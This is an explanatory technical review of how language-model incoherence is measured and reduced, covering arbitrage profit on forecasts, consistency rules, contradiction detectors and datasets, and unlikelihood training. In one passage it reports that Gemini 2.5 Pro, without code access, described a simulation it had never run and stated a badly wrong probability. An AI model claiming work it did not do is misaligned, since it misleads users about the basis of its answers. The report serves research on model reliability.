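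GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.199. Newer models were not necessarily better, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both less coherent on average than GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may account for some of the differences. Rounding can't explain even the lowest average profit, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a profit of at most 0.00005. The worked example above is unusually bad for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, for which the profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days.

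The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The range is probably narrow because no forecaster can do much better on a single day's stock returns. Still, the models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On this task, a tester could therefore have used consistency to guess fairly well, before the market opened, which models would be more accurate.

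Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for the remaining experiments, partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. Its incoherence was mostly systematic. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only a little.

Adding questions that link two stocks, such as whether both will fall, increased the profit by 0.0024, more than the entire original average. Part of the increase could come from having more events to bet on, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events, four about one stock alone and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint probabilities only had to stay below the single-stock ones. The linked sets gave a profit 0.00097 higher than the dispersed sets for two stocks,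 and 0.0021 higher when two days replaced the two stocks. The model had particular trouble making probabilities add up correctly across separate questions.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the user to every question, and some notes raised the profit about tenfold. The notes that raised it significantly included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from two notes, one saying that the user felt optimistic about the stock and the other that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. The gut-feeling result is weaker evidence of self-contradiction than the battery result because the user's guesses were themselves inconsistent. The same note accompanied every question, so the user guessed 70% for an event in one session and 70% for its opposite in another.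 A model that gave some weight to each guess would become incoherent as a result.

Asking all 14 questions in one query reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently make its answers fit together when the related questions were in the same query.

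### Ten rules for forecasters

Two years earlier, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of real events against ten rules. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another, which Gemini's Donbas answers broke, is that an event can't be more probable than something it implies. A third is that the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ must equal the probability of both.

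Their bettor trades with a market maker that adjusts its prices as the bettor trades. If a model gives probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

This formula penalises conflicts near 0 and 1 more heavily. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both have totals that miss 1 by 0.1, but the first gives a profit of 0.010 and the second gives 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs, so the profits in the two studies aren't comparable.

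Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when the profit reached 0.01. By that standard o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions generated from news articles. It broke the implication rule less often, on 27% and 18%.

The link between coherence and accuracy depended on the rule. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional-probability rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. For all ten rules combined, they were 0.62 and 0.49. These combined correlations are in the same direction as Andrews and Sarkar's 0.91 but much weaker, which suggests that their result may not hold for other subjects.

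In the 2024 study, the researchers also tried to correct GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it several related questions, working out a coherent set of answers and returning the corrected forecast. This made the forecasts more coherent on the rule used to correct them, but not reliably on other rules, and didn't reliably make them more accurate.

A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase rules by answering 50% to everything. It would do badly on the 14 stock-return events, because a bettor could sell a quarter of a ticket on each of the four ranges, collect 0.50, pay out 0.25 and keep 0.25. Mistral Small 3.2's average of 0.199 is not much better. Testing all the linked events at once makes it harder to pass this way.

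### A model that answers only in probabilities

Some companies now sell models that output only probabilities. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, takes a document and a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. Its developer calls it a typed-decision model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev on 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For 100 items, the labels were the three used in natural language inference. The other 60 items were medical research questions.

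For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and whether it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. To avoid the ambiguity of English negative questions, they worded the second as "Is it true that the label is not X?" They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning turned off. They read off the probability it gave to "yes" as the next word, and separately had it state its probability as a number.

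| | Average distance of the total from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-word probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent of the three, but its paired probabilities still missed a total of 1 by an average of about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. Yes-or-no answers would have hidden some of this inconsistency. If a tester had rounded Jev's probabilities to yes or no, 32 pairs would have looked contradictory, but the probabilities in about 91 pairs added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1.

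Jev mainly erred by giving the labels too much probability when asked about them separately. Its answers for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When the researchers asked it to choose among the labels in a single question, the probabilities always added up to 1. Asking about all the options at once is therefore the better way to get a distribution over them.

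In these results, Qwen tends to reject both a statement and its negation when judged by its next-word probabilities, but to accept both when judged by the probabilities it states. A published figure for incoherence therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get its probabilities.

Sending Jev all of an item's questions in one request didn't reduce the average miss, which stayed at 0.064. That conflicts with what Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B. This may be because Jev handles each question in a request separately, but TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design.

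### Separate chats and new evidence

Filbry and colleagues asked three models related questions about politics, business and technology, either in separate chats or in a single chat. They used 30 sets of questions: ten on an event and its negation, ten on rising thresholds like those in the Donbas example, and ten on two wordings of the same question. In separate chats, almost every model gave incoherent answers to more than half of the sets of each type. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model.

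The rates are high partly because any mismatch counted as a violation, including probabilities of 50% for a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election and 55% for a win by anyone else, which add up to 105%. Some mismatches may also be due to chance, because the researchers didn't set the temperature to zero. A few of the paired wordings also differ in meaning. Qwen 2.5 gave a 70% probability to courts blocking a set of postal-voting rules and 60% to courts striking them down. This counted as a violation, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

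The drop within one chat is still too large to dismiss, and it agrees with the result for GPT-OSS-120B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared record from one conversation to the next. Within a chat, a model can subtract its earlier answer from 1, which makes the two answers consistent without improving the first.

They also tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule says that the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true:

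$$p(\text{hypothesis}\mid\text{evidence})\propto p(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hypothesis})\;p(\text{hypothesis})$$

In one test, models played Twenty Questions. For each candidate animal, a model stated how probable each answer was, and the researchers combined those figures using Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers. Without reasoning, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged for every model. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own figures for up to ten questions.

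A second test used invented proteins and gave all the necessary probabilities in the prompt, so there was a correct answer. In one case, the correct probabilities were 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and exactly the right figures with reasoning. Harder versions had no exact formula. On these, when Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, it described a simulation it had not run and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%.

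Unlike the stock-return study, these tests check whether a model revises its probabilities correctly, which it could fail to do even if they were coherent at every moment. The tests also suggest that some incoherence comes from having too little room to calculate.

### What a low arbitrage profit leaves open

The profit depends on which events the tester includes. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new event. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0 on one event and its negation, and 0.25 on the 14 stock-return events. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same events. The profit also depends on the limit on total stakes. A gap of 0.03 gives a profit of 0.015 if the bettor needs two equal bets to exploit it, and 0.01 if the bettor needs three.

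A dogmatic forecaster can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and fit together, so no bettor is guaranteed a profit against it, though any sensible bettor would expect to make one.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The median arbitrage profit over several kinds of linked questions was just 0.0001, but the model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, which satisfies many of the rules automatically. The overall median hid failures on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, where the model seemed not to know the answers. There, the median profits from negated and reworded questions were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Andrews and Dragonevskiy both propose using arbitrage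 profit as a training penalty, and these results are one reason to be cautious about doing so.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that models could appear well calibrated and still assign lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged. Calibration is averaged over many questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas coherence tests compare answers about the same case.

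A model's stated probabilities also may not be what guides its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients. In one session they asked for the probability of a disease, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability summed up everything the model had inferred about the patient, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient had the disease. In all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, the decision did add information. The improvement was small for the stronger models. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

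Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for the possible subgroups. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well did not necessarily pass this check. A low arbitrage profit is therefore good evidence that a model's stated forecasts won't contradict each other on the tested events, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model will act.

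## Finding contradictions in free text and collecting them as negative examples

With linked questions, the tester knows in advance which answers would conflict, but in free text someone has to find two passages about the same thing and judge whether both can be true. A story of 300 sentences contains 44,850 pairs of sentences.

A developer can also use each contradiction the search finds as a negative example, made up of a later claim and the earlier text it conflicts with. If the search flags a harmless reply by mistake, training will make similar harmless replies less likely. Training also does nothing about contradictions the search misses.

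### Writing the same sentence twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had a model write a short encyclopaedia entry and then write each of its sentences again. This avoided comparing every pair of sentences.

In one entry, about the computer scientist William T. Freeman, ChatGPT gave his date of birth as August 15, 1955, and his birthplace as the United States. A small program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and the researchers removed the object. They then gave ChatGPT the preceding text and asked for a next sentence that supplied the missing object. This time it gave the year as 1960. Removing only the object kept the topic fixed but left room for a different claim. Asking for a paraphrase would have allowed too little variation, and asking for any next sentence would have allowed too much.

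A judge model then read both sentences and the text before them, explained whether they conflicted, and answered yes or no. Finally, it rewrote the first sentence without the disputed detail, which left only Freeman's birthplace. Wikipedia gives the year as 1957, so both dates were wrong. The researchers repeated the cycle three times and deleted any sentence that the judge still flagged.

| Model | Sentences with a contradiction (%) | Share of these that web text could not settle (%) | Judge's precision (%) | Judge's recall (%) |
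|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.7 | 35.2 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0 | 30.1 | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9 | 20.5 | 74.4 | 83.2 |

The rates come from human labels on 360 entries about 30 subjects. ChatGPT was the judge in every row. Its precision is the share of flagged pairs that were contradictory, and its recall is the share of contradictory pairs it flagged.

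The contradictions found in about one in six of ChatGPT's sentences in 2023 were between samples, like contradictions between sessions. The researchers asked the model for a second version of each sentence, whereas a user would have seen only one. The comparison between models is also a little uneven. The researchers generated the second sentence at temperature 0 for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but at temperature 1 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, which repeated themselves at temperature 0.

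Like the tests with linked questions, this method needs no source of facts. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators found nothing on Wikipedia or through web search that settled the disputed point, so a program that checks claims against web pages could not have checked them. On short questions, though, giving ChatGPT relevant documents lowered the share of answers that the judge flagged from 18.2% to 12.7%.

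The repair step eliminated between 76.3% and 89.5% of the contradictions by cutting information from the text. Mündler and colleagues report that the repaired texts kept at least 95% of their informative facts. But they counted a sentence as informative if it caused no contradiction, so the sentence about Freeman still counted after the repair removed the date.

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of writer. On ChatGPT's entries, GPT-4 had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 82.1%. Llama 2 had a higher precision, 95.3%, but found only 45.8% of the contradictions, and Vicuna found 25.1%. A judge like Llama 2 would badly underestimate a contradiction rate. It could still be useful for collecting negative examples, since nearly everything it flags is a real contradiction, but the examples would probably be the obvious ones.

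### Rates within one long text

Newer measurements look for contradictions that a reader could find. Wang and colleagues, for example, found an average rate of 2.74% in replies about images. That rate leaves out contradictions inside any of the model's working that had leaked into the reply, because their judge recorded only the leak in those cases.

Models have more opportunities to contradict themselves in fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their checker, which runs on o4-mini, picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of every error. It found 0.113 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The worst of the well-known open models, MiniMax-M1, had 3.447.

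GPT-5 and GPT-4o each made about one error in every eleven stories, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words, compared with 1,241 for GPT-4o's.

Li and colleagues also counted errors that are not strictly contradictions, such as shifts of tone, abandoned plot lines and anachronisms like an iPhone in Victorian London. Their category for names, appearances and quantities is closer to the definition used here. In that category, GPT-5 made 0.061 errors per 10,000 words, Gemini 0.132 and Claude 0.224.

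The checker also misses a lot. The researchers had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and the checker found 550 of them, with a precision of 88.4%. If it does equally well on errors that arise naturally, the true rate is

$$\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{0.884}{0.550}\approx 1.6\times\text{reported rate}$$

which would put GPT-5 at about 0.18. Two professional novelists found only 171 of the planted errors. They earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so a careful reader might do much better.

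Contradictions in these stories tended to come well after the fact they contradicted. For dates and times, the original fact appeared on average 23% of the way through a story and the contradiction 49% of the way through. A test that looks only at short passages would miss most of these. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), in which models extended stories step by step in a simulated world, similarly reports that stopping after 10 steps would have missed 36.9% of the contradictions that appeared within 20 steps for a group of Qwen models, and 56.1% for a group of frontier models. An even spread would give 50%, so these figures don't show that contradictions become more frequent as a story goes on.

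Li and colleagues also found that, in two Qwen models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning that the model was less certain of each next word. A developer with access to the model's word probabilities could check the uncertain passages first.

### Relabelled pairs and contradictions written to order

Stories from a strong model are a poor source of negative examples. GPT-5's 1,990 stories total 18 million words but contain only about 180 flagged errors. It takes thousands of examples to train a detector or to teach a model to avoid such errors. Researchers have collected them from existing NLI data, people and models.

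The NLI data take the least work to collect. The researcher treats the premise as something a speaker said earlier and the hypothesis as the speaker's reply. Pairs labeled "contradiction" supply the contradictory replies, and the other pairs supply acceptable ones. Most NLI pairs don't come from conversations. Those in Dialogue NLI do, but they cover only the personal facts in one set of chats, and their labels come partly from rules.

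Nie and colleagues paid people to write contradictions for DECODE, the ParlAI project's dataset of contradictory conversations. Each worker received part of an existing conversation, added one or two lines so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said, and marked the lines it contradicted. Nobody could contribute more than 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's style. The workers produced 17,713 contradictory conversations. For 4,121 of these, three other people all agreed that there was a contradiction, and the researchers kept those for testing.

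Nie and colleagues then used the examples to train detectors based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that classifies text. One version read the whole conversation at once. The other compared the last line, $u_n$, with each earlier line $u_i$ by the same speaker, and took the highest probability of a contradiction:

$$\hat{y}=\max_i f(u_i,u_n)$$

The detector that read the whole conversation was 96.9% accurate on contradictions written by people, against 93.2% for the pairwise version. The researchers then removed the contradictions by deleting the lines that the last line contradicted. The whole-conversation detector correctly reported no contradiction in only 34.4% of these cases, compared with 78.4% for the pairwise one. It had evidently learned what a contradictory line tends to look like, and often flagged such lines even when they no longer contradicted anything.

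The pairwise detector scored 84.7% and the other detector 70.0% on conversations between people and chatbots, half of which were contradictory. Pairwise detectors trained on Dialogue NLI and on general NLI pairs scored 75.3% and 73.2%. At least for pairwise detectors, then, contradictions that people had written in conversations were better training data than relabelled pairs.

### Why most alarms can be false

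In real conversations, far fewer than half of the lines are contradictions. The raw chatbot conversations contained 381 contradictions in 8,933 lines, even though the researchers had told some of the workers to provoke them. The pairwise detector flagged 74.3% of the contradictions, but its precision was only 23.9%, so it produced about 280 correct alarms and 900 false ones.

The arithmetic explains why. If a share $\pi$ of lines are contradictory, and a detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless lines, its precision is

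$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Here $r$ was 0.743 and $f$ about 0.105, so the precision would be 88% if half the lines were contradictory, and 7% if one line in a hundred were. The detector therefore becomes less useful for collecting examples as the model it monitors contradicts itself less often. At the 1% rate, a developer who used the flagged lines as negative examples without checking them would mostly be penalising harmless replies.

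Language models that act as judges have this problem too. The judge that Wang and colleagues used had a precision of 53.7% for contradictions on a test set in which about 70% of the replies had some fault, so its precision on ordinary replies is probably lower. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect faults, using about 52,000 replies on which three judge models had agreed about every fault. This raised its precision for contradictions from 36.7% to 60.0%.

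Mündler and colleagues asked their judge directly about contradictions, and a later study gives a reason to do so. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models chains of rules along with a statement that contradicted one of the steps. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only the last counted as correct. Models trained to reason chose it only some of the time, and the others almost never did. The prompt didn't tell the models to choose "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted, so the results suggest that models seldom point out a contradiction unprompted, but don't show whether they can detect one.

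A detector is least trustworthy on replies that it was used to select. Nie and colleagues had BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot from 2020, generate many possible replies, and used the detector to pick one that it didn't label contradictory. By the detector's count, contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1% of replies, but people who read the replies found a fall from 31.8% to 25.6%. (The chatbot had already contradicted itself in half of the conversations, so neither starting figure is a normal rate.) Most of the apparent improvement came from selecting replies that the detector misjudged. A developer who selects negative examples with a detector should expect it to overstate the improvement in the same way, and needs people or a different detector to measure the result.

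### Contradictions that models produce themselves

The contradictions models produce may differ from those people write on request. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of contradictions from eight models, including ChatGPT, Meta's OPT-66B and several versions of BlenderBot.

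They began by looking for questions likely to provoke a contradiction. In one conversation, a speaker mentions having hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other asks whether the speaker practises often. Two of the models, replying as the first speaker, denied ever doing ballet. To find such follow-up questions automatically, the researchers used a chatbot's probabilities to compute

$$\frac{P(\text{question}\mid\text{context without the turns since the statement})}{P(\text{question}\mid\text{context without the statement})}$$

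The ratio is high if the question is much harder to predict without the statement, which should be the case if the question is about that statement. The researchers selected the roughly 4,350 conversations with the highest ratios.

For each conversation, the researchers generated 100 candidate replies from a model and kept one that a detector trained on DECODE had rated likely to be contradictory. Three people then judged it. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them saw a contradiction and as acceptable if none did. This gave 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 acceptable ones. The researchers left out replies in which only one person saw a contradiction, roughly a fifth of the total.

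The judges often disagreed. Their kappa was between 0.41 and 0.47, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sato and colleagues found that when one person saw a contradiction in a model's reply, the other two both agreed only 30.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for DECODE's contradictions. Many of the models' replies were ambiguous. For example, one speaker reported a promising interview, and when asked how it had gone, the model replied that it must have gone well because the company had called to set up an interview. That is a contradiction only if both remarks refer to the same interview.

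About 30% of all the replies were contradictory, but the researchers had chosen questions to provoke contradictions and then chosen the replies that looked most contradictory. A smaller trial gives a better idea of the normal rate. Seven models answered randomly chosen questions, the researchers kept each model's most probable reply, and ten people judged each one. For questions about the previous speaker's latest turn, at least one person saw a contradiction in 27.7% of replies, at least three did in 4.7%, and at least four did in 1.6%. Choosing follow-up questions raised these figures to 34.0%, 7.1% and 3.3%. Most of the 30% therefore probably comes from selecting the replies.

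Seven of the eight models sometimes contradicted themselves within a single reply. For example, OPT-66B wrote that it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. Such replies made up 8% to 24% of the contradictory replies that the researchers examined from each of these models. None of ChatGPT's contradictions were of this kind, and neither were any of the 200 human-written ones from DECODE.

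Sato and colleagues compared detectors trained on different kinds of examples. The detectors in the first four rows of the table below were trained on the same number of examples, about 16,000, and the one in the last row on about twice as many. The figures are percent accuracy on tests in which half the replies were contradictory. For the collection of model replies, the figure is the average over the eight models.

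| Training examples | Contradictions written by people | Replies from eight models | Chatbot conversations from DECODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NLI pairs | 77.7 | 63.0 | 72.9 |
| Dialogue NLI pairs | 77.1 | 57.2 | 73.6 |
| Written by people (part of DECODE) | 95.2 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| Produced by models | 84.2 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Written by people (more of DECODE) | 95.8 | 61.3 | 82.9 |

The detector trained on part of DECODE scored 95.2% on contradictions written by people, but only 54% to 66% on replies from the eight models, where guessing would score 50%. Training the detector on models' replies raised those scores to between 69% and 80%, even though the researchers always tested it on a model whose replies it had not seen.

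That comparison puts DECODE at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen the models' replies, both acceptable and contradictory, for their high scores from a DECODE-trained detector. Many of the acceptable replies were therefore ones that such a detector mistakes for contradictions, and another detector with similar training would tend to make the same mistakes. The chatbot conversations from DECODE did not go through this selection. On those, training on models' replies beat training on the same number of human-written examples by only 3.8 points, and training on the larger set of human-written examples did better than either. Sato and colleagues suggest that the larger set did best because, like the test, it contained conversations between strangers.

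Examples from models still seem better when the numbers are equal, but the type of conversation and the number of examples also matter.

### Asking a model to write contradictions

A developer can also instruct a model to contradict itself. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this method to collect 6,130 contradictory conversations from ChatGPT, each with an explanation of the contradiction. Models trained on them to detect contradictions scored between 95% and 97% on further conversations of the same kind, up from between 34% and 64% before training.

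The detectors may have scored highly by recognising ChatGPT's style rather than by identifying contradictions. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory conversations, but the acceptable ones came from two older datasets. Wen and colleagues could have ruled this out by having ChatGPT write the acceptable conversations too.

*RankJudge* includes matching instructions for faultless replies, and its instructions for contradictions are meant to remove other easy clues. It tells the model to avoid simply reversing an earlier statement, to use different wording and not to repeat the earlier claim just before contradicting it. A detector then has to compare the meanings of the two passages. However, these instructions also produce some pairs that don't strictly conflict.

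The most useful examples for training a model not to contradict itself are the contradictions it produces in ordinary use, because those are the replies that training needs to make less likely. A detector can help find them, but the developer should also sample replies that it rates as safe, or the collection will contain only contradictions that the detector already recognises. People should confirm the contradictions. Harmless replies that the detector flagged are worth keeping as positive examples, since they show the model what it may still write.

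Such a collection is harder to build with better models. Of the 10,503 contradictory replies that Sato and colleagues collected, only 113 came from ChatGPT, which contradicted itself in about 2.6% of cases despite the selection. The rest came mostly from models that are now obsolete.

### A warning is not a penalty

A developer who has collected contradictory replies might be tempted to add them to the ordinary training data under a heading such as "Wrong: do not write this". A human reader would understand. Likelihood training, however, raises the probability of every word in a text, including the words that the heading warns against. If a prompt $x$ is followed by a warning $w$ and then a bad reply $b$, the training maximises

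$$\log p_\theta(w\mid x)+\log p_\theta(b\mid x,w)$$

The first term trains the model to write the warning, and the second trains it to follow the warning with the bad reply. Neither term penalises $b$. A negative example in the sense used here needs a loss that lowers the probability of $b$.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses "negative examples" to mean texts that only carry a warning. Enkhbayar trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on different versions of data about security flaws in computer code. One version presented flawed code as correct, and another put the same kind of code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Others described the flaws in prose, mentioned them in fiction or news articles, or contained only secure code. Enkhbayar mixed the flawed material with clean code, then asked the trained models for programs that could easily contain such flaws, such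 as programs that query a database.

| Training data | Outputs with flawed code (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7 |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3 |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7 |
| Descriptions in prose, without code | 33.3 |
| Mentions in fiction and news | 23.3 |
| Secure code only | 10.0 |

The warnings gave little or no protection. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With so few, the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit from the warnings. The smaller increases in the table could be due to chance, but the rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large for that.

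Every output from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning. This fits the two terms above, since the model had learned the whole pattern of a warning followed by flawed code. The result is also a little less alarming than the percentage alone, because a user would at least see "DO NOT USE" above the code. Similarly, a chatbot that labeled a contradictory claim as wrong would not really be asserting it. The danger is that the model might later drop the warning and keep the claim, but this experiment didn't find that happening.

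Enkhbayar also examined another small model, Gemma 2 2B, and found an internal feature related to running code that was about equally active whether or not the flawed code came with a warning. Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from producing one. The evidence doesn't establish this, because both kinds of text contained flawed code and should therefore share some features, even if other features could distinguish them.

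The study covers only code and models with at most 3 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about contradictions in a large chatbot. A test on a larger model points in a similar direction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents for each of several false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Adding disclaimers to the documents weakened the effect of the training only for egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most contradictions a developer would want to remove are much less obvious, so the developer can't rely on labeling them as wrong to have the same effect as penalizing them.

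## Training a model to give contradictory replies low probability

The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of each word in a bad reply. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. One model in the paper, continuing a sentence about the languages in a song, ended up writing "Portuguese" over and over. Later that year, Li and colleagues used the same loss to discourage contradictions.

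### The loss and its weight

Suppose $y^-$ is a reply that contradicts the context $x$. The unlikelihood loss adds up a penalty for each of its words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{t}\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,\,y^-_1,\dots,y^-_{t-1})\bigr)$$

A word with probability 0 costs nothing. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, at 0.9 it is 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Training minimises the sum

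$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ is the ordinary loss, the negative log-likelihood of the positive examples. The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts, and $\alpha=0$ gives plain likelihood training.

Welleck and colleagues applied the penalty to words that the model repeated in its own generated text. When their likelihood-trained model always chose the most probable next word, 42.9% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. A short round of unlikelihood training reduced this to 13.0% and hardly changed the model's perplexity on ordinary text. They also tried penalising a random tenth of the generated words, whether or not those words were repeats. This reduced repetition to 25.3%, more than half of the reduction achieved by penalising repeats.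 Some of the benefit of a penalty can therefore come from pushing the model away from its usual output, rather than from the particular errors in the negative examples. Li and colleagues did not run a similar control for contradictions.

### Where the probability goes

A language model computes a score $a_i$ for each word in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

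Differentiating the penalty $-\log(1-p_n)$ for a single penalised word $n$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_n}=p_n,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a_j}=-\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\,p_j\quad\text{for every other word } j$$

Training lowers the penalised word's score by an amount proportional to its probability, and raises each other word's score in proportion to its current probability. The formula does not depend on what the words mean.

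In an invented example, a speaker has said that they dislike running, and the model is about to complete "I ... running" with one of three words. It gives "love" a probability of 0.60, "adore" 0.30 and "despise" 0.10. Both "love" and "adore" contradict the context, but the negative example contains only "love". The table shows what happens if training changes the three words' scores directly, with a step size of 1.

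| | "love" | "adore" | "despise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Change in score at the first step | −0.60 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Probability after one step | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Probability after seven steps | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

After one step, the probability of "love" has fallen by 0.24, but nearly all of that has gone to "adore", so the probability of a contradiction has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.87. If the step had lowered only the score of "love", three quarters of the lost probability would have gone to "adore", because "adore" started out three times as likely as the third word. But the step also raises the scores of the other two words, and it raises that of "adore" three times as much, so the share that goes to "adore" is even larger. Further steps raise the probability of a contradiction again, and after seven it is back at 0.90, although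 the probability of "love" is then almost zero.

A positive example helps much more here. One step of likelihood training on "despise", with no penalty, would reduce the probability of a contradiction from 0.90 to 0.69. Adding the penalty on "love" with a weight of 1 would reduce it further, to 0.65. Any experiment that introduces positive and negative examples together therefore leaves open which of them caused the improvement.

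The example treats the scores as independent, which makes the penalty look less effective than it may be. A real network computes the scores of "love" and "adore" from mostly the same parameters, so a change that lowers one may well lower the other. Whether a penalty also lowers the probability of other wordings of the same contradiction therefore has to be measured.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that when training directly lowers the log-probability of one output, most of the lost probability moves to whichever other output was already the most probable. It calls this the "squeezing effect". The effect is stronger if the penalised output was improbable to begin with. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, so its cause is the conversion of scores to probabilities, not anything particular to language.

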